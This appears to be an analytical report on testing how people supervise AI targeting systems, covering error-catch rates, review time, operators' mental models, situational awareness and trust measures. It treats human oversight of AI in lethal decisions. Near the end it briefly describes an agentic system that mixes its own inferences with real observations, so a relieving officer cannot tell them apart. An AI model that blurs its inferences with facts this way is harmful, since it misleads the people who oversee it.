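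| Task | Clinicians alone | System alone | Catch rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
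| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

Clinicians working with the system were more accurate than the system alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians had been more accurate than the system to begin with. The radiologists who read knee scans caught two-thirds of the system's errors, compared with 42% for the endoscopists in the colorectal study. But the radiologists also overturned one in five of the system's correct answers, so they made its results worse overall, while the endoscopists improved them.

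Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. The knee scans do not fit that account well, because the radiologists corrected 203 errors. However, they also changed 249 correct answers to wrong ones. A tester who reported only the catch rate would have ranked them above the endoscopists.

### What sets the catch rate

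An operator can catch an error only if she knows or sees something that the system missed. In the same clinical counts, when a clinician had already reached the right diagnosis and the system then gave a wrong one, the final diagnosis was right in 75% of 3,367 cases. When both had started out wrong, the final diagnosis after another look at the same evidence was right in only 12% of 2,701 cases.

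An analyst who looks at the same blurred frame as the classifier will tend to be wrong in the same cases. A radar track, an intercepted call or a view from another angle gives her a separate basis for judgement, provided that it did not pass through the same model. It may also matter whether she forms a judgement before seeing the system's output. The clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the system's, whereas Maven's yellow box may be what first draws the analyst's attention to the truck.

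People find it harder to stay alert for errors as the errors become rarer. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), an Army War College commentary, draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because attention wanes when people have little to do but monitor a display. In a milder case, waning attention cancels the gain from a more accurate system. Suppose an analyst never changes a correct label and catches half the errors of a 90% accurate classifier, for a joint accuracy of 95%. If her unit then receives a 95% accurate classifier, and after weeks without a visible mistake she stops catching errors, joint accuracy is still 95%, even though the classifier makes half as many errors.

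Catching errors is also a skill, and people learn it by finding out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told any participants the right answer after each case. The typical study consisted of one session with about 30 cases and no practice. When participants received feedback, human-AI pairs performed somewhat better relative to the better of the human or AI alone, although the evidence was tentative. AI explanations were associated with clear losses when participants received no feedback and with apparent gains when they did.

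Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what human-AI pairs can achieve. That may be true in a radiology department, where a biopsy or an operation often settles the diagnosis. The conclusion is less reassuring for an air campaign, where an analyst may not learn what a truck was until months after the strike, if ever. She is then like the participants who got no feedback, unless her unit provides feedback in training with recorded cases.

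The operator must also be free to act on her doubts. If she suspects that a label is wrong but has no authority to hold the nomination, or expects a reprimand for slowing the cell down, she may not correct the error, and the catch rate counts only corrections. The best arrangements let her report a pattern of errors as well as reject individual labels. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers in the exercises that shaped Maven noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Such a fix raises p for every operator, which rejecting individual labels cannot do.

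### How much time each nomination gets

The average time available to check each nomination depends on the number of reviewers and nominations. Twelve reviewers who each work one eight-hour shift a day have a total of 5,760 minutes. If the system produces 1,000 nominations a day, each gets an average of 5.8 minutes. If nominations quadruple and staffing stays the same, each gets 1.4 minutes. These figures assume that nobody takes a break, briefs a colleague or waits for an image to load, and that only one person reviews each nomination. Requiring two reviewers would cut the lower figure to 43 seconds per reviewer.

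An analyst with 5.8 minutes can call up earlier footage of the truck or look for a second source, but with 1.4 minutes she can do little more than look at the picture. Suppose that the classifier is 90% accurate and that the shorter review time cuts the share of errors she catches from 50% to 20%. At 1,000 nominations a day, 50 of the 100 wrong ones get through. At 4,000, 320 of the 400 wrong ones get through, so a fourfold increase in output leads to more than six times as many undetected errors.

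The staffing figures are invented, but the volumes are realistic. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives an estimate by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes the figure of 5,000 a day to Project Maven. That figure describes what the software can handle, not how many targets people could examine, and twelve reviewers would have 69 seconds for each.

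Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units can one day make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of roughly 20 people, like the one in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, divided those decisions evenly, each person would have about 72 seconds per decision.

The manufacturer's claims support the same point. In an interview that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replays, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Sankar offers this as a measure of productivity. But even if that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes, including planning, which limits how much checking the person can have done.

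Manson describes how such a pace affected an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic. He came round to the system and, as GZERO Media recounts, found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. One man's story cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that initial scepticism does not guarantee lasting protection.

A common policy response is to demand more review. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people can hardly verify these systems' recommendations under time pressure, and they want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If three stages each need a review, the twelve reviewers have 1.9 minutes for each review instead of 5.8. The requirement is sensible only if it comes with more staff or fewer nominations. To keep 5.8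 minutes for each of 4,000 nominations, the unit would need 48 reviewers, even without extra stages.

### Who decides what the operator has to catch

The analyst has little control over how long she can spend on each alert, because whoever sets the threshold decides how many reach her. For the detector in the previous section, in the area where 1% of 10,000 objects were targets, the high setting produces about 100 alerts and the low setting 1,089. Over an eight-hour shift, a single analyst would have almost five minutes for each alert at the high setting and 26 seconds at the low one. With the extra 989 alerts, the system finds 19 more targets. That may be worthwhile in a missile defence cell, but whoever chooses the low setting should know how much less time it leaves the analyst for each alert.

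The officials who accept a system for service also accept its error rate. If they settle for 90% accuracy instead of 95%, the operator has twice as many errors to find. Her headquarters decides how many people share the work. Whoever writes the concept of employment decides whether she sees the image before the label, whether she needs a second source and whether she may refuse. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls for developmental tests to inform that document as well as the design, so the writers should have measurements to work from. CSET says commanders should set the time, place and context in which a unit may use such a system, and warns organisations against hasty or under-resourced decisions based on a false idea of what AI can do.

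In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a ground vehicle crossing a minefield while a drone scanned the roads ahead. In some versions, the human had to approve the AI's classification of each road. In others, the AI could override the human, or the two divided the terrain according to who was better at it. The AI was faster than the human, but its performance varied more from one terrain to another. With the same technology, changing the human's role significantly changed travel times and the number of mines hit. Some combinations produced results outside the range between the human alone and the AI alone. The humans were also simulated, using simple rules such as growing more suspicious after a long run of clear roads, so the study cannot show which arrangement would suit real soldiers. It does show that testers who measure only the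 technology can miss large differences in the outcome.

Responsibility for performance is different from blame. An operator is responsible for performance when the result depends on what she does, as it does whenever her catch rate appears in the formula. She is to blame only if she fell short of what others could fairly expect of her. With 1,000 nominations a day, 90% accuracy and a catch rate of 50%, the twelve reviewers let through 50 errors, or about four per reviewer per shift. Each error is recorded under the name of a reviewer who may have done the job exactly as its designers assumed. Anyone with the test results could have predicted the number of errors before the first shift, but not which nominations would be affected. Whether a reviewer should be held legally or morally accountable for one of these errors depends on what she could have known and done about that case.

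### People have always worked with fallible sources

An experienced officer might say this problem is not new, since someone has always had to decide what to believe when scouts misjudge distances, informers lie and radar operators mistake birds for aircraft. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the US military has long used automation in weapons and targeting, and that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process and AI that controls it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) note in *Beyond Targeting* that large staffs and rigorous procedures did not prevent NATO from bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or US forces from striking a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

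The older ways of working also wore people down. Stanley (2026), in written testimony to Congress as the Pentagon's AI chief, describes analysts exhausted by repetitive video. He says better models were not enough, and that the breakthrough came from building the technology around how people make decisions under pressure. If software takes over the searching and copying, analysts could spend the time saved on checking. The formula partly supports his account, since a rested analyst with a second source on the same screen may well have a higher catch rate than a tired one without it.

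That depends on how the saved time is used. The published claims for Maven are mostly about more targets and fewer people, which suggests that much of the time has gone into increasing the number of targets. Klare notes that many analysts worry that officers have less and less time to review targets and that this raises the risk of error.

Units that use the same model may also receive the same errors. If the model gives ten units the same wrong label for a type of vehicle, their agreement will look like confirmation. Scouts usually make different mistakes, so a staff officer who compares their reports can often spot the wrong one. The officer can also ask a scout how good his view was, and learn over time which scouts exaggerate. What an officer learns about a model's errors may no longer apply after a software update.

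Operators cannot check some outputs at all before a decision is due. Pfaff points out that an operator can, at least in principle, verify whether a vehicle is a tank, but not whether a forecast of the enemy's intentions is right. Even hindsight may not settle the question, because the best available plan may have failed, or a plan based on a spurious pattern may have succeeded. He proposes that commanders ask instead whether people and machines together fit the environment well enough for the mission. He thinks this comes more naturally to soldiers, since they already judge combat units that way and expect to revise their plans on contact with the enemy. But when nobody can tell which outputs were wrong, nobody can measure what share of errors operators catch, and an instruction to check the output gives operators no standard to check it against.

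## How tests show whether operators understand a system

An analyst will catch more of a classifier's errors if she knows where to expect them. For that she needs an accurate mental model of the system, which is her working idea of what the classifier responds to, where it works, where it fails, where nobody has tested it, and how much confidence it assigns to a given label. Knowing where it works, fails or is untested is called boundary awareness.

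An operator can understand a system without knowing its algorithm. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding its thermodynamic cycle, because they only have to predict what will happen when they turn the dial. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) similarly defines a mental model as a label for each possible input, "true" if the person trusts the system to get it right and "false" if not. Percentages suit a classifier better, since it may be right seven times in ten on some kinds of image. With either kind of label, testers can compare what the operator expects with what the system does.

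### The framework of 2024

In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) completed a framework for testing how people and AI-enabled systems work together. The office announced it in May, along with frameworks for testing models, systems integration and operations (CDAO, 2024).

The framework gives an example of a dangerous mental model. An operator believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know", but it always returns its best guess from a fixed list of categories, even when none of them fits. When the classifier, working as designed, labels a school bus as a target, the operator assumes that it would have reported any uncertainty, and the bus comes under fire.

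One sentence of instruction could have corrected the operator's belief, but more practice with familiar vehicles could not have exposed the mistake. This is because, when every vehicle belongs to a category on the list, a classifier that always assigns a category behaves exactly like one that assigns a category only when it recognises the vehicle.

The framework lists 13 concepts for testers to examine, grouped by the stages of a decision cycle that many officers learn: observe, orient, decide and act. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends an action for each, and the table summarizes these recommendations.

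| Stage | Concept | What testers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Whether operators can predict what the system will do |
| | Boundary awareness | Whether operators know the system's limits |
| | Situational awareness | What operators know about their surroundings, using more than self-report |
| | Objectivity of information | Whether its accuracy and uncertainty meet operators' needs |
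| | Utility of information | Whether it helps operators complete their tasks |
| | Interpretability of information | Whether operators understand it when workload surges |
| | Explainable AI | Whether explanations change decisions and mission results |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Whether trust fits performance in each condition |
| | Emergence | Unplanned behaviour that appears in free-play exercises |
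| | Workload | The load on operators in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Act | Function allocation | How the programme divides tasks between people and machine |
| | Usability | How well each part, and then the whole, suits the task |
| | Training quality | How well training works for representative personnel |

Testers cannot yet measure all of these equally well. CDAO says that several concepts need new survey scales, and that explainable AI and emergence have no ready-made measures. The framework is only guidance, and the Department of Defense manual on operational testing sets the binding procedures.

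### Five ways to test a mental model

The framework suggests assessing operators' mental models and boundary awareness through knowledge tests, predictions on unseen cases, controlled changes in what operators are told, risk choices and interviews.

A knowledge test consists of questions with known answers, such as "Can the classifier decline to give a label?" or "Did the training images include snow?" It requires few resources, and the first question would have exposed the belief that endangered the school bus. But it covers only what the testers think to ask, and an analyst who answers correctly in a classroom may fail to apply the answer when snow appears on her screen. Even people who know a system's instructions word for word can misjudge what it will do. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people predicted a chatbot's behaviour from the written instructions they had given it, and they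 overestimated its desirable traits and underestimated its undesirable ones.

Asking people to predict a system's output on new cases shows whether they can apply what they know about it. Popowski and colleagues tested 1,250 people this way, using 25 algorithms that rank social media posts. Each participant studied a feed that one algorithm had ranked, practised with feedback, and then predicted without feedback which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Participants whose description of the algorithm was completely right predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

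However, 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns got nearly every answer right by marking down posts that were 15 to 17 days old. Their rule worked because a post's age happened to be correlated with its use of first-person pronouns in that collection. The same rule would probably have failed on posts from another month.

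Testers can also tell one randomly chosen group of operators, but not another, that the training images contained no snow. Any clear difference in how the two groups treat snowy images then comes from the warning. The comparison does not show whether either group is as cautious with those images as it should be.

Risk choices give operators something to lose. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people machine translations of spoken French. Participants could accept the translation of each sentence or replace it with a professional one, and a separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question. A correct answer earned participants 12 points if they had replaced no sentences, nine if they had replaced one out of four, and six if they had replaced two. They lost six points if they missed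 an error that made the program answer wrongly.

With these payoffs, participants' choices give evidence of what they believe. Suppose a participant suspects one sentence out of four, and let p be the chance that it contains an error serious enough to spoil the answer. Accepting the sentence earns 12(1 − p) − 6p points on average, or 12 − 18p, while replacing it earns nine, so replacing it is better when p exceeds one in six. Someone who replaces a sentence presumably thinks the risk is at least that high or dislikes losing points, but the choice alone doesn't show which. Participants with only basic French tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty, and their results did not improve with practice as other participants' did.

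Han and colleagues also varied the help that participants received. Some saw a transcript of the French, some saw highlights over the errors in the translation, and the rest saw neither. The highlights improved accuracy but encouraged participants to depend on them, while the transcripts were more helpful for understanding where the system failed. With 15 people in each group, these results are only suggestive, but they give testers a reason to include some cases without the usual aids, because an operator who scores well by following highlights may not know when to expect an error.

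Interviews can uncover beliefs that no tester anticipated, such as the theory about the age of posts. But people can give vague answers that no evidence would disprove. Many participants in Popowski and colleagues' study listed several features, such as views, retweets and the date, but did not say how the algorithm combined them. An interviewer can press for detail by asking what the system would do in a particular case, which amounts to a small prediction test.

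### A prediction test with numbers

Suppose testers want to know whether analysts understand the truck classifier. They collect 300 recorded images that the analysts have never seen. A third show conditions within the classifier's known limits (open desert by day), a third show conditions near those limits (desert at dusk), and a third show conditions outside them (woodland). The testers run the classifier on every image but don't show the analysts the results.

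Testers show an analyst each image and tell her what the vehicle is. She then predicts which label the classifier will give, with "no label" among the options, and how likely it is to be right. If she had to identify the vehicle herself, she might get it wrong and predict poorly even if she understood the classifier well. The "no label" option shows whether she shares the mistaken belief in the school-bus example. She gets no feedback until the end so that she doesn't learn the answers during the test.

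In this invented example, the classifier is right on 95 of the desert images, 70 of the dusk images and 30 of the woodland images, or 65% overall. The testers grade the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. They compare each analyst's score with that of someone who knows only the average success rate and forecasts 65% every time.

| Forecaster | Desert by day | Desert at dusk | Woodland | All images |
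|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 65% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Analyst A: 90% by day, 70% at dusk, 40% in woodland | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Analyst B: 90% everywhere | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Analyst A beats the average-only forecast, so she knows something about where the classifier works. Analyst B does worse than that forecast because she expects the classifier to succeed in the woodland, where it usually fails. If the testers had used only desert images, both analysts would have passed with the same score, because testing familiar cases doesn't show what an analyst expects in unfamiliar ones.

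Yes-or-no forecasts would make this even harder to see. On the desert images, an analyst who always predicts that the classifier is right will be correct 95% of the time without knowing anything about its limits. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tests forecasts of how AI models will behave after training, avoids this problem by measuring accuracy on a set in which half the behaviours asked about appeared.

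The mix of images also affects the overall score. If 270 of the 300 images came from the desert by day and 15 from each of the other settings, Analyst B's overall score would improve from 0.29 to 0.09, even though she would understand the classifier no better. Testers should therefore report each setting separately.

Even within one setting, some analysts know more than others about when the classifier is right. Suppose that shadows fall across the vehicle in 40 of the dusk images, and that the classifier is right on 16 of these and on 54 of the other 60. One analyst has noticed the pattern and forecasts a 40% chance that the classifier is right when there are shadows and a 90% chance when there are none. This analyst scores 0.15 on the dusk images, while Analyst A, who forecasts 70% for all of them, scores 0.21. In Lee and See's terms, the trust of the analyst who noticed the pattern has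 better resolution.

People routinely use their experience of a system to predict how it will handle new cases, and their predictions can be poor. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how people judge a language model's ability to answer some questions after seeing it answer others. It found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the tasks people choose to give them, because the models' strengths do not follow the pattern people expect. For example, an analyst impressed by the classifier's record in the desert may be the first to try it in woodland.

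### Awareness of the present situation

An analyst can know that the classifier fails at dusk and still not notice that it is getting dark. Situational awareness means knowing what is happening now. In the usual definition it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. To apply her mental model in time, the analyst has to see that the light is fading, realise that the labels are becoming less reliable, and expect more errors in the next half hour.

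The easiest test is to ask people how aware they were, but their answers show only perceived awareness, because people cannot report what they don't know they missed. An analyst who never noticed the fading light may rate her awareness higher than a colleague who noticed it and worried about what else she had missed. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore calls for measures beyond self-report, and advises test planners not to promise these measures unless adequate resources will be available.

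In the best-known alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), testers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask questions such as how many vehicles have entered the area in the past five minutes. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* explains that the questions should be clear, relevant to the task and easy to mark as right or wrong. It also describes the Situation Present Assessment Method, in which testers ask questions while the task continues. That method suits live operations, which testers cannot pause, but each question takes some of the operator's attention.

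The freeze technique has a good record of detecting differences in awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, cites an analysis of 152 studies that compared conditions in which researchers expected awareness to differ. The technique detected the difference in 85.5% of these studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with proper freezes, separate analysis of the questions and enough participants. These results compare groups or conditions, so they do not show that the technique can be used to determine whether a particular analyst is aware enough for her job.

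Military researchers have also used this kind of test outside the laboratory. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a training exercise that paused at two set times each day until every staff member had answered a quiz on their monitor. The quiz's writers need to know in advance what will be happening when it appears, which is easier in a scripted exercise than in a free one.

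Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that as workload rose in an unmanned vehicle task, operators' awareness fell by about 20%. A test at a comfortable pace would therefore overstate how much analysts know about their surroundings during a busy shift.

### Finding the limits before testing the operator

Testers cannot grade an analyst's knowledge of the classifier's limits until they know those limits themselves. If nobody has tested the classifier in snow, the right answer to a question about its performance in snow is "untested", and an analyst who confidently predicts success or failure is wrong.

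Larwood and colleagues offer questions that can guide the search. Testers should measure accuracy separately for each type of object and setting, and compare the developers' data with data from where the unit will operate. They should also ask whether the errors follow a persistent pattern, because that determines what an operator can learn. If the classifier fails mainly on vehicles under canvas, she can learn to check those, but if she can see no pattern in the errors, she can learn only how common they are.

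No test programme can cover every combination of light, terrain and vehicle, so the Department of Defense guidebook suggests focusing on extreme cases and on conditions that were rare in the training data. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a workshop report from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, also recommends gathering data selectively, looking for anomalies and using simulation to explore edge cases before a system enters service.

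Researchers can avoid the problem by building the limits into the system themselves. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people worked with AIs in a simulated battle. The researchers designed each AI to stop attacking and walk towards the enemy under particular conditions, for example when an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who worked out the condition knew when to leave the AI switched off. They also found ways round the fault, such as luring the enemy out of that corner so that they could keep using the AI. A training unit could add a fault to a practice version of a classifier and see which analysts discover it. That would test how well analysts learn a system's limits, but they would still need to learn the limits of the real classifier.

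### Ordinary crews and changing software

US law requires operational field tests to establish whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users", as ARLIS notes. The Department of Defense guidebook says testers should assess training using representative personnel, and rules out engineers, contractors and hand-picked "golden" crews.

Experts are a poor substitute for ordinary operators because their knowledge changes what they can predict. An engineer who built the classifier knows that it chooses from a fixed list, so the school-bus error would never occur to her. Popowski and colleagues similarly point out that an ornithologist could predict the answers of an algorithm that tells crows from ravens, but most people could not. Han and colleagues found that experience helped only people who already knew some French. An expert crew's results may therefore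 show that a system is understandable in principle, even if the soldiers who will use it cannot predict it.

An update can cause even a crew that knows a system well to miss its errors, a problem that *A Case for Backward Compatibility* addresses. Suppose a classifier identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly, and its ten errors are all on trucks under canvas. An analyst who has learned this checks every canvas-covered truck and corrects all ten errors, so together they get every vehicle right. An update then raises the classifier's accuracy to 95%, but its five errors are now on uncovered vehicles. The analyst still checks only the canvas-covered trucks and misses all five, so the pair's accuracy falls to 95% even though the classifier has improved.

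An analyst may hear about a new version of a system, but some changes are never announced. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes in agentic systems, which pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools along the way. Their behaviour can change with their instructions, their tools or the contents of their memory, even if the underlying model stays the same. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agentic system maintains the picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the system's earlier inferences mixed with actual observations and cannot tell which is which. Under current practice, nobody has a reason to retest the system or its users, because the software has not changed.

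### Systems too complex to predict

Popowski and colleagues found that an algorithm's complexity made little difference to whether people could predict its output. Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it much as they would have, and 54% of the time otherwise. They could predict a large language model's ranking by writing quality, but did little better than chance with an algorithm that simply counted commas, because it did not occur to them to look at commas. These results count against the objection, in its general form, that modern models are too complex for anyone to form an adequate mental model of them.

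The results are less encouraging for military users than they first appear. The two posts in each pair were far apart in the algorithm's ranking, which made the task easier. Popowski and colleagues also stress that predicting errors is a different task and often requires some knowledge of a system's internals. An analyst can easily predict that a classifier will label a tank correctly, but she needs to predict when it will mistake a school bus for a tank.

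Agentic systems are harder still. Richard and colleagues say that the person supervising one needs a usable idea of its current state, its likely next actions and its limits, and the authority and time to intervene. If the system moves a unit down its list of priorities, it may have received new intelligence or misinterpreted the commander's intent, and the output can look the same in both cases. They argue that operators' mental models of these systems remain useful but need continual updating and support, because a single round of training is not enough.

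The usual reply to the objection is that commanders can restrict a system to conditions that operators can recognise. The analyst then needs to know that she may use the classifier only in open desert, by day and below a certain height, and to notice when one of those conditions no longer holds. She does not have to predict how the classifier will behave in every setting. Testers can check whether she recognises the limits by showing her scenes from both sides of each one and asking whether she may use the system.

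This works best when the limits are visible and nobody is trying to exploit them. Makers of automated cars already specify the weather, road types and speeds in which the car may drive itself. Richard and colleagues recommend a similar approach for military command, but warn that the conditions of war are much harder to specify in advance and that an adversary will work against the limits. The rules allow the analyst to use the classifier in open desert at noon, for example, but an enemy can create a new condition there by draping trucks in an unfamiliar material. Larwood and colleagues add that a system may have difficulty detecting that it has reached the edge of its permitted conditions, and that confirming the limits are in the right place is an unsolved research problem. Brittle models can also fail in conditions well within those limits.

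A commander can also choose a different system. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may produce a better team than a more capable one that people cannot predict. In the update example, an analyst who knew about canvas got better results with the 90% accurate classifier than with the 95% accurate one. Testers can compare systems this way only if they measure the results typical operators get with each one, and give those operators enough time to learn where each one fails.

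## How trust and reliance are measured

An analyst who knows where a classifier fails may still accept its label there because she is tired, rushed or under orders. Testers therefore have to measure her trust and reliance separately from her understanding. They can ask her how much she trusts the classifier or record what she does with its labels. Neither method is settled, and the Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that its measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are not yet comprehensive or mature.

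### What questionnaires ask

Many researchers use the Jian scale, a questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and most of the others express confidence, such as "The system is reliable". Jian and colleagues collected words that people associate with trust and distrust, asked people how closely the words were related, and turned the resulting clusters into statements. This is good evidence that the statements reflect what people mean by trust, but little evidence of how people with high scores will act.

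Heather Wojton and colleagues published the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) in 2020. It has nine statements, also rated from 1 to 7. Four concern understanding, such as whether the respondent understands the system's limitations, and five concern performance, such as whether the system performs consistently. The team tested it on one military-affiliated and one civilian sample. In both, the answers fell into these two groups and predicted scores on related questionnaires.

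*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa and other Army researchers, objects that the data behind such scales come mainly from civilians or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiering. It also argues that general statements about "the system" don't capture what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle.

On reliance-intention items, people predict what they would do, for example whether they would let the classifier screen a road without checking its labels. These items come closer to measuring behaviour, but the answers are still predictions, usually about an imagined situation. Testers can validate such an item only by comparing people's predictions with what they later do in the same task.

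A high trust score is not evidence that an operator relies on a system well. An operator who wrongly believes that a classifier can answer "I don't know" would probably agree strongly that she understands its limitations, and this mistake would raise her TOAST score. The score also covers the system as a whole, so six out of seven might be reasonable for a classifier in open desert but dangerously high among trees at dusk. Even a reasonable score cannot be used to predict which of the classifier's labels she will accept.

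Researchers also disagree about what the scores measure. DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* describes a request from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, for better ways to assess users' trust. The office wanted to separate confidence in a system's accuracy from hope that it will work, and asked whether distrust is the low end of trust or a separate attitude. The answer affects scoring because testers often reverse the Jian scale's distrust items and average all 12, which gives an analyst who is both confident and wary a middling score, the same as a colleague with no opinion.

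Questionnaires are still worth using because they are cheap, testers can give them before and after training, and they provide some evidence of the beliefs behind an operator's behaviour. If analysts' trust scores fall after a software update but they keep accepting labels at the same rate, testers have a reason to ask why the acceptance rate has not fallen too.

### Counting what operators do

To measure reliance, testers record each output, what the operator did with it and how long that took. They also need the true answer for each case. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as "hostile" or "not hostile" and gets 800 of them right. Analyst C reviews every label and either accepts it or switches to the other one.

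| | Analyst C follows | Analyst C rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System right (800) | 760 correct acceptances | 40 wrongful rejections |
| System wrong (200) | 40 errors of commission | 160 catches |

The rows give the analyst's catch rate, which is 80% (160 of the 200 wrong labels), and her wrongful rejection rate, which is 5% (40 of the 800 correct labels). Anyone acting on her decisions needs the rates in the columns, which show how often those decisions are right. Of the labels she accepts, 95% are correct, compared with 80% of all labels before her review. Of the labels she rejects, 80% are wrong.

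Analyst C's overall reliance rate, the share of all labels that she follows, is 80%. Analyst D has the same reliance rate but follows 640 of the right labels and 160 of the wrong ones. His catch rate and wrongful rejection rate are both 20%, and 80% of the labels he accepts are right, the same as if he had picked them at random. Final answers are right 92% of the time with Analyst C and 68% of the time with Analyst D. A tester who reported only the reliance rate would miss this difference.

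When there are more than two categories, an analyst can reject a wrong label and replace it with another wrong one, so testers should count rejections and correct replacements separately. They should also include vehicles that the system left unmarked, because otherwise the table contains no errors of omission.

Acceptance is also ambiguous, because an analyst who accepts a correct label may have relied on it or may have recognised the vehicle herself. Testers can separate the two by asking for her own answer before showing her the label, then counting how often she changes it. Because answering first may change how she works, they should do this in only part of the test.

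A good system also makes few errors. A 95% accurate classifier makes about 50 errors in 1,000 labels. If an analyst catches 20 of them, her measured catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be from about 26% to 54%. Testers can add errors to get a better estimate, but the analyst may notice that the system has got worse and grow more suspicious than she would be on duty.

### Ability to discriminate and readiness to accept

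An operator can catch more errors either because she has become better at spotting them or because she rejects more labels. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, distinguishes these explanations.

The theory assumes that right labels seem more plausible to the analyst on average than wrong ones, but that some wrong labels seem more plausible than some right ones. She accepts a label when how plausible it seems exceeds a mental cut-off, which works like the classifier's threshold.

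Her ability to discriminate, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong labels, in standard deviations. If H is the share of right labels that she follows and F the share of wrong labels that she follows, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For Analyst C, H is 95% and F is 20%, so d′ is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. For Analyst D, both shares are 80% and d′ is zero. The position of the cut-off is −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a negative value means a general readiness to accept. The usual version of the theory also assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, which real data may not.

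The next two analysts have the same ability, with a d′ of 1.5, but different cut-offs.

| | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Final accuracy, system 80% right | Final accuracy, system 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst E, ready to accept | 93% | 49% | 85% | 72% |
| Analyst F, reluctant to accept | 60% | 11% | 66% | 75% |

Analyst F catches 89% of the wrong labels, while Analyst E catches only 51%. Yet Analyst E gets much better results than Analyst F with the more accurate system, and only slightly worse results with the weaker one.

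Ordering an analyst to be more sceptical mostly moves her cut-off, so she catches more errors but also rejects more correct labels. To raise d′, her unit has to give her something that helps her tell correct labels from wrong ones, such as a second sensor, more time or practice with feedback. A tester who sees the catch rate rise after training should therefore check the wrongful rejection rate before calling the training a success.

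### How an average hides poor calibration

Suppose a system is right 95%, 80% and 50% of the time in three equally common conditions, and operators follow it 75% of the time in each. Mean reliability and mean reliance are both 75%, so calibration looks perfect when only the averages are compared.

Reliance is 20 points too low in the first condition, 5 points too low in the second and 25 points too high in the third. These gaps cancel out in the average. The operators rely on the system equally whether it is nearly always right or no better than chance, which in Lee and See's terms means their trust has no resolution.

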